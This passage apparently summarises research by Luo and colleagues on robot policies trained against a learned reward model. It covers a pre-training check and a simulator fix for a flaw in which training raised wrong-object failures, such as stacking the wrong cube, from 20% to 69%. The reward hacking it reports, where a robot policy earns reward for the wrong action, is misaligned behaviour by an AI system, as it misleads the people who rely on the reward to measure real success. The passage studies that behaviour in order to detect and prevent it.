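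Luo and colleagues turned the condition into a check that a team can run before training. The team records the starting policy's attempts, labels the outcomes, and compares the average score of wrong-object failures with the average score of the attempts those failures could replace. This took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check gave the right answer in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, the check correctly predicted that the robot would stack the wrong cube more often. The rate rose from 20% to 69% of attempts.

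They also found a fix that works when training in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and renders the images again, and Robometer scores the new images. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measure. Withholding the reward whenever another drawer moved did not work, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers too.

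The check works only if someone defines the failure in advance. A team that counted only successes would have seen the robot improve. Nor can a team label a kind of failure that it hasn't thought of or that the starting policy never produces.
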